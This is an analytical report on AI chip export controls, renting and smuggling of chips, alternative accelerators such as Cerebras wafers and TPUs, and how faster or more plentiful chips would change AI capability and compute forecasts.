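Chip manufacturers face separate rules under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which makes them presume that certain advanced processors need a licence unless they can show otherwise. Designers can apply for approved status, and BIS (2026) extended the application deadline to December 31, 2026. The November 2026 rule then narrowed the ways designers without that status can overcome the presumption. This makes it harder for Chinese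 companies to order chips from TSMC under another name, but a legitimate start-up with an unusual design also has more to prove than an established company.

### Renting chips abroad after November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could legally rent the Nvidia chips they were not allowed to buy, as long as the data centre was outside China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency was mapping this trade after Kimi K3 drew attention to it. For some of China's best developers, renting GPUs had been an easier way to get large-scale computing than switching to Ascend.

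The new rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or have parent companies, in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule covers chips by performance, so a foreign data centre could not avoid it by switching from Nvidia to TPUs or wafer-scale processors.

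China can still obtain some American chips through licensed sales and smuggling. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets the US government license sales of certain chips to China, up to half the number that the maker ships to American customers. Nvidia's H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so 880,000 of them would match Huawei's output for 2026. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Since servers and cooling use some of that power, this could be 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies' known holdings at the end of 2025 were only about 1 million, so the official share of 5% may be much too low.

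Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the computing capacity installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including rented and smuggled chips.

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: China may rent through American clouds | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
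| Strict: no remote access, smuggling or H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12, which implies that Chinese firms would otherwise get about half of their computing through the routes it closes. Fast growth in Chinese chip production would also matter more under strict controls, more than tripling the computing available to Chinese firms in 2030, compared with an increase of about two thirds under looser rules.

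According to Rhodium Group, supporters of strict export controls, including Anthropic, believe that AI may be only months away from developing its own successors. They think the United States has to use its computing lead during that time, and that any delay in tightening controls could hand the lead to China. Opponents, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei and speed up the improvements that would make the controls useless. Production figures favour the supporters' case until about 2028, because Huawei cannot make enough chips however many customers it has. The opponents' argument is stronger over a longer period, since CXMT's HBM output is growing fast and software improves with use.

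### Whether other chips spread power or concentrate it

One view is that more kinds of chips spread power by ending Nvidia's ability to decide who gets computing and at what price. Anthropic, the best example, obtained over a million H100-equivalents, mostly from Amazon and Google, and its models now compete with theirs. If it had depended on Nvidia alone, it would have been bidding against OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta for the same GPUs.

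The opposing view is that the new chips move power from Nvidia, which sells to almost anyone, to companies that keep their chips. Nvidia benefits commercially from having many customers because its largest ones are designing their own accelerators. In the quarter to January 2026, most of the growth in its data-centre revenue came from buyers other than the hyperscalers. Google and Amazon own the chips, the clouds and competing models, so they can favour their own laboratories when capacity is short. If TPUs replaced a million H100-equivalents of Nvidia GPUs, Google would own all of that capacity, including the almost half that buyers outside the five hyperscalers would otherwise have owned. Selling TPUs outright would change this, but the first big buyer was Anthropic.

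Both views are partly right because they concern different groups. Alternative accelerators have made the market more competitive for the few companies that can spend tens of billions of dollars, and Anthropic has benefited most. They have changed little for small companies and universities, and the new American licensing rules further favour the large American cloud providers. In China, Ascend gives developers a supply of chips that Washington cannot easily cut off, although growth in that supply still depends on equipment and memory that export controls make scarce. DeepSeek V4 comes closest to confirming that alternative chips widen access, but DeepSeek reportedly used Nvidia GPUs for part of its training.

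## Forecasts of how faster or more plentiful chips would change AI capability

Alternative chips matter only to the extent that they add capability. They could help developers train larger models, give models more time to reason before a deadline, speed up reinforcement learning, or run AI agents that do AI research. Each of these has its own bottleneck, and faster chips often leave much of it in place.

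### More computing power for training

Scaling laws fitted to past training runs predict that models improve less than proportionally as training computing power increases. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between AI developers, assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research computing power, so quadrupling that power only doubles the pace. This assumption gives a sense of scale but is not a measurement.

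OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its whole Cerebras order is equivalent to at most 237,000. If half of OpenAI's capacity went to research, and the wafers took over customer traffic and freed an equal amount of GPU capacity for research, research computing would rise by 28% and the pace of progress by 13%. The last wafers are due in 2028, when OpenAI's fleet will probably be much larger, so the gain would be smaller by then. But the wafers would free more GPUs if those GPUs had been running at their fastest and least efficient setting.

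### Reasoning before a deadline

When an answer is useless after a deadline, a faster chip lets a model complete more tasks. *Engagement Process* (2026) measured the effect of a deadline by limiting models to 1,000 tokens. One model got 78.6% of its answers right when length was ignored, but only 28.4% were both right and within the limit. For a second model with about the same accuracy, that share was only 3.7%.

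GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard tier has an implied speed of 54 tokens a second, at which 1,000 tokens take 18.5 seconds. At 750 tokens a second, the same time is enough for nearly 14,000 tokens. If the first model could finish almost every answer within 14,000 tokens, its success rate would rise from 28% towards 79%. More speed could not raise it further, because the remaining answers are wrong at any speed.

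Training can achieve part of the same gain. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model when to stop thinking and act. In simple games, the model's performance held up as time pressure increased, while other methods got worse. The study counted time in tokens, so its results don't show how the model would perform against a real clock. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites tests on Gaia2, a benchmark with time-sensitive tasks, in which models performed worse when set to think harder. Faster chips would reduce the time that extra thinking takes on such tasks.

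Such deadlines are common in only some kinds of work. OpenAI suggests using its Ultrafast tier to diagnose outages, analyse market signals and help customers during a call, but most programming and research can wait a few minutes.

### Tool calls and Amdahl's law

An agent alternates between generating text and using tools, for instance to search the web or run a program. A faster chip shortens only the generation. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole task:

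speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s),

where p is the share of time spent on generation and s is how many times faster generation becomes. Suppose a task takes ten minutes, six of them for generation. If generation becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.6 minutes, and the other four minutes stay the same. The task now takes 4.6 minutes, so it is about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant generation would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

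The 60% in this example is realistic for some work, but measured shares vary widely. *JS²* (2026) found that the model accounted for 60 to 72% of the time on web-search tasks and almost all of it on short coding problems. *SPORK* (2026) measured tool time on business-database and browsing tasks, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) measured it for command-line agents. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave agents a fixed amount of time and found that running tools took 54 to 73% of it. The table applies Amdahl's law to these results.

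| Task | Source | Share of time spent on the model | Speed-up if the model is ten times faster | Speed-up if the model is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding problems | *JS²* | 99.9% | 9.9 | over 700 |
| Business databases | *SPORK* | up to 84% | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Web browsing | *SPORK* | up to 63% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Command-line work | *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* | 43 to 52% | 1.6 to 1.9 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
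| Running code under a time limit, large model | *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | 45% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| The same, small model | *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

These shares depend on the model's original speed. The large model in the table generated 70 tokens a second and the small one 127. A slower frontier model would spend a larger share of its time generating tokens, so a faster chip would help it more.

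Time spent on the model also includes waiting in a queue. *JS²* reports that queueing replaces decoding as the main delay when many requests compete for the same machines. In that case, adding chips would help users more than making chips faster.

People cause delays too. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed 253,391 tool calls from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The calls took 418 hours in total, about 78 of which fell outside the tools' own running time. The study suggests that some of that time may have been spent waiting for approval.

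Amdahl's law assumes that the agent does the same work as before, but the agent could use the time saved to make more attempts. If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time and attempts are independent, five attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify a successful one. Software tests often provide this, but a faster AI chip does not shorten the time they take to run.

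### Faster reinforcement learning

In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) timed the stages of reinforcement learning for models with 8 billion parameters on 32 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Generation, in which the model writes its practice answers, took 65 to 72% of each training step. Speculative decoding made generation up to 1.8 times as fast and the whole step up to 1.41 times as fast. By the same timings, making generation ten times as fast would make the whole step 2.5 to 2.8 times as fast.

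The gain could be larger for models that write long answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which generation took more than 90% of the time. A few very long answers can also delay everything else. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that 99% of the answers were complete within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. For most of that time the GPUs were serving very few requests, which is when a wafer's speed for a single user is most valuable.

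However, developers can avoid most of this delay without new chips. Iso and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which 12 machines kept generating answers while 4 others updated the weights. Generation then held up training for only 10.4 seconds of a 75-second step. Speculative decoding cut this to 0.6 seconds, so a faster chip would save almost no additional time. It could still reduce the number of machines needed for generation, but that depends on total output per dollar, which is usually higher for GPUs than for wafers. Asynchronous training also has a drawback, because the model learns from answers generated by a slightly older version of itself, which can slow learning. Wafers would be most useful in those cases.

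### AI agents doing AI research

Developers could also use fast chips to run AI agents as researchers. One reason to prefer faster agents over more agents is that agents working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which a single faster agent avoids. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this duplication in its model, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress.

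But a faster AI agent still has to wait for experiments to finish. OpenAI says its staff commonly start a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast lets them go through several rounds in a working day. The time saved depends on how long the experiments take. If an agent needs two hours to plan and analyse an eight-hour experiment, making the agent 14 times as fast shortens the cycle from 10 hours to 8.1. With a one-hour experiment, the cycle falls from 3 hours to 1.1.

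Economists disagree about how much experiments limit the overall pace of research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that this depends on whether researchers must test ideas at the scale of frontier models. If they must, extra research labour achieves little without a matching increase in computing power. If small experiments are enough, AI researchers could make much faster progress with the chips they have. There is little data, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

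In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median respondent reported that AI had doubled their coding productivity. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) argues that this implies a much smaller gain for AI research overall, because computing power limits the rest of the work. If that is right, more chips for experiments would speed up AI research more than faster chips for AI agents would. Wafer-scale processors are poorly suited to experiments that involve training large models.

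### What customers pay for speed

Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 7, 2026. It was about 2.5 times as fast as the standard service and cost six times as much, at $150 instead of $25 per million output tokens (Willison, *Claude*, 2026). By May, fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 cost $50, only twice the standard rate (VentureBeat, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is here with 3x cheaper fast mode*). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same twofold premium in November, at $80 instead of $40.

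These prices imply a cost for each hour saved. A job that needs 144,000 output tokens costs $3.60 in standard mode and takes an hour at 40 tokens a second, the speed Xie and colleagues report for standard Opus 4.6. In the original fast mode, it took 24 minutes and cost $21.60, so the customer paid an extra $18 to save 36 minutes, or $30 for each hour saved. With Opus 4.8's prices and the same speeds, this falls to $6. The real cost is higher because fast mode also charges more for prompts, which can be very long in agents' work.

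A company might pay $30 to save an hour of an engineer's time, but saving an hour on a job that runs overnight may be worth nothing. Anthropic's *Fast mode* recommends fast mode for interactive work such as live debugging and standard mode for long autonomous tasks. That advice is credible because it steers some customers away from the more expensive product.

Anthropic has not published how many tokens it sells in fast mode. The falling premium could reflect lower costs, more competition or too few customers at the original price. It is also weak evidence of what customers would pay for the much larger speed-up from wafer-scale chips.

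Xie and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their own firm, SemiAnalysis. In April 2026, 80% of its AI spending went to Opus 4.6's fast mode. When Opus 4.7, a better model, came out without a fast mode, many of the firm's engineers refused to switch. They stayed with Opus 4.6 even though its fast mode had slowed from over 100 tokens a second to about 70, only 1.75 times the standard speed.

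The firm made this choice with its own money, but the 80% overstates how much of the work needed speed. If the rest of the spending went to standard Opus at a sixth of the price, fast mode produced only about 40% of the tokens. SemiAnalysis is also an unusual customer. Its AI spending reached an annual rate of $10 million, and it sells research on the chip industry, which gives it an interest in active competition between chip designs.

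Cerebras ran the timed test on Humanity's Last Exam and sells the machines, so it has the most obvious interest in the result. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast finished about seven times as fast as Claude Fable 5, but Er describes their accuracy as comparable, so the speed saved time without improving the score. The exam has no deadline, and one with a deadline would be a better test of whether speed adds capability.

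### Forecasts that events have begun to test

The best-known forecast covering specialised inference chips is part of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that global AI computing capacity would grow from 10 million to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

Dean included a future Cerebras wafer in the forecast but assumed that the leading AI company would rely on its own inference chip. This imagined chip has 17.8 TB of HBM, about 400 times the memory of a WSE-3, and as much silicon as 60 H100s. A thousand of them could run 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. For early 2027, Dean chose a speed between these, with about 4,000 chips running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second.

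Wafers could not provide that many copies soon. On the earlier estimates for Kimi K3, which uses only 104 billion parameters per token, OpenAI's entire 750-megawatt order would serve about 56,000 long requests at once if it consisted of CS-4s. Dean also allocates only 6% of the leading company's computing power in 2027 to running AI researchers, compared with 35% for experiments by the end of that year. Faster inference chips would therefore directly affect only a small part of the computing budget for research, even in a scenario of extremely fast progress.

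Some of Dean's numbers can already be checked.

| Forecast from April 2025 | Evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025 | About 20 million, according to Epoch AI | Close, slightly low |
| Packaging and HBM limit production, but wafers do not before 2028 | Right for 2025, but 3-nanometre wafers ran short in 2026 | Partly right |
| A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations by February 2026 | Roughly 9 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 | Probably too high |
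| A Cerebras wafer with 72 GB and 34,000 TB/s in 2027 | The CS-4's wafer has 44 GB and 43,200 TB/s | Bandwidth came early; memory is still open |
| 230 tokens a second for AI researchers in early 2027 | Up to 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 | Speed came early; the number of copies is unknown |

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, graded its 2025 predictions in early 2026. It found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Computing capacity was mostly on schedule, but that was not enough to keep the rest of the forecast on time. This assessment is the forecasters' own, covers a single year and is now out of date. In April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 as behind, with the others undecided. It also reports that the forecasters had moved their expected dates for automated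 coding earlier again.

Epoch AI bases its projections on supply trends. Its *AI in 2030* examines the investment, data, hardware and energy developers would need if scaling continued to the end of the decade. Epoch AI also reports that chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued from the 14.2 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025, the world total would reach about 55 million at the end of 2026 and 144 million a year later, exceeding Dean's forecasts of 40 million and 100 million.

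The largest training runs seem to be growing more slowly than an earlier trend implied. The growth path that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph projected in 2024 would put the largest run at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, twice the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so this is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

Sevilla predicts a shortage of computing power for agents with long contexts, which would raise the price of the most capable models. The predicted price increase has not yet appeared. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $50 for Fable 5.1. Companies can also ration a scarce service without raising its price by setting usage limits, such as those on OpenAI's Ultrafast.

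Epoch AI's figures imply that market shares will change little in 2026. If total sales grow 2.5-fold that year, the 23 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI expects from Nvidia would be about 65% of the market, compared with 63% in 2025. The TPUs' share also seems to have been steady since the end of 2025.

Analysts expect Cerebras to grow much faster than the market, from a very small base. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* estimates its 2025 revenue at $510 million. In August 2026, the investment site Zacks put analysts' average forecasts at about $850 million for 2026 and $3 billion for 2027. Core revenue in the second and third quarters came to $441 million, so the 2026 figure is within reach. Reaching the 2027 figure would take an average of $750 million a quarter, more than three times the latest quarter's revenue. Cerebras itself expected $3.7 billion from its order backlog over the two years,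 so the analysts are roughly assuming that it delivers on schedule.

Market researchers agree that inference overtakes training but disagree about when. Futurum (2026) says this happened in 2025, measured by infrastructure spending. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts it by 2030, and ABI Research forecasts it by 2033 (*Cloud AI Inference Workload Capacity Consumption to Surpass Training by 2033*). These firms measure different things, such as dollars and gigawatts. Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference, since much of that training consists of inference. These forecasts are therefore a poor guide to wafer demand.

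### The bet on small models

SemiAnalysis changed its opinion of SRAM chips because of demand, not because the hardware had improved. Until about six months before their May 2026 article, Xie and colleagues thought the wafer's weaknesses outweighed its speed. Nvidia's deal with Groq and SemiAnalysis engineers' preference for fast tokens changed their minds. They now believe that once a model is capable enough, developers will choose extra speed over extra intelligence.

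Xie and colleagues are therefore betting on distillation, the method OpenAI used to train the small Codex-Spark on a larger model's output. They expect a 120-billion-parameter model to match GPT-5.5 by about May 2027. If they are right, two wafers could hold the weights of a model as capable as the 2026 frontier models, compared with 59 wafers for Kimi K3. Cerebras could then serve many more users with the same number of machines.

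Sevilla also expects small models to match today's frontier quickly. But better models will exist by then, and customers may want the newest one for their hardest work. Xie and colleagues say only that people "may" pay for very fast tokens of GPT-5.5's quality a year later. GPUs would also serve the smaller model faster and more cheaply than they serve today's frontier models. In the MeshRT tests, wafers ran a 120-billion-parameter model about six times as fast per user as H200s did, so they would keep a speed advantage, though newer GPUs would narrow it.

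OpenAI has since started running the full GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers, so Cerebras depends less on distillation. Distillation now matters more for cost, which affects how many people could use the service.

### Dates to watch

| Date | What to watch | How it would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | The joint Nvidia and Cerebras service, and any figures for its total output | High output per dollar at around 1,000 tokens a second per user would strengthen the speed claim |
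| Early 2027 | Cerebras's revenue for 2026 and its outlook for 2027 | An outlook far below $3 billion would point to late deliveries or weak demand |
| March 2027 | A training run near 2 × 10²⁸ operations, Dean's forecast for that month | Such a run would show that developers are turning more plentiful chips into much larger models |
| May 2027 | A 120-billion-parameter model that matches GPT-5.5 on independent tests, including long agent tasks | Success would make wafers far cheaper to use for capable models |
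| During 2027 | The memory of the CS-5's wafer | Much more than 44 GB would reduce the number of wafers per model; no increase would leave large models expensive to serve |
| End of 2027 | Epoch AI's estimate of world capacity | A total well above 144 million H100-equivalents, with a rising share for chips that avoid scarce parts, would support the capacity claim |
| By the end of 2028 | OpenAI's decision on another 1.25 gigawatts from Cerebras | A further order after long use would be stronger evidence of the value of speed than the original contract |
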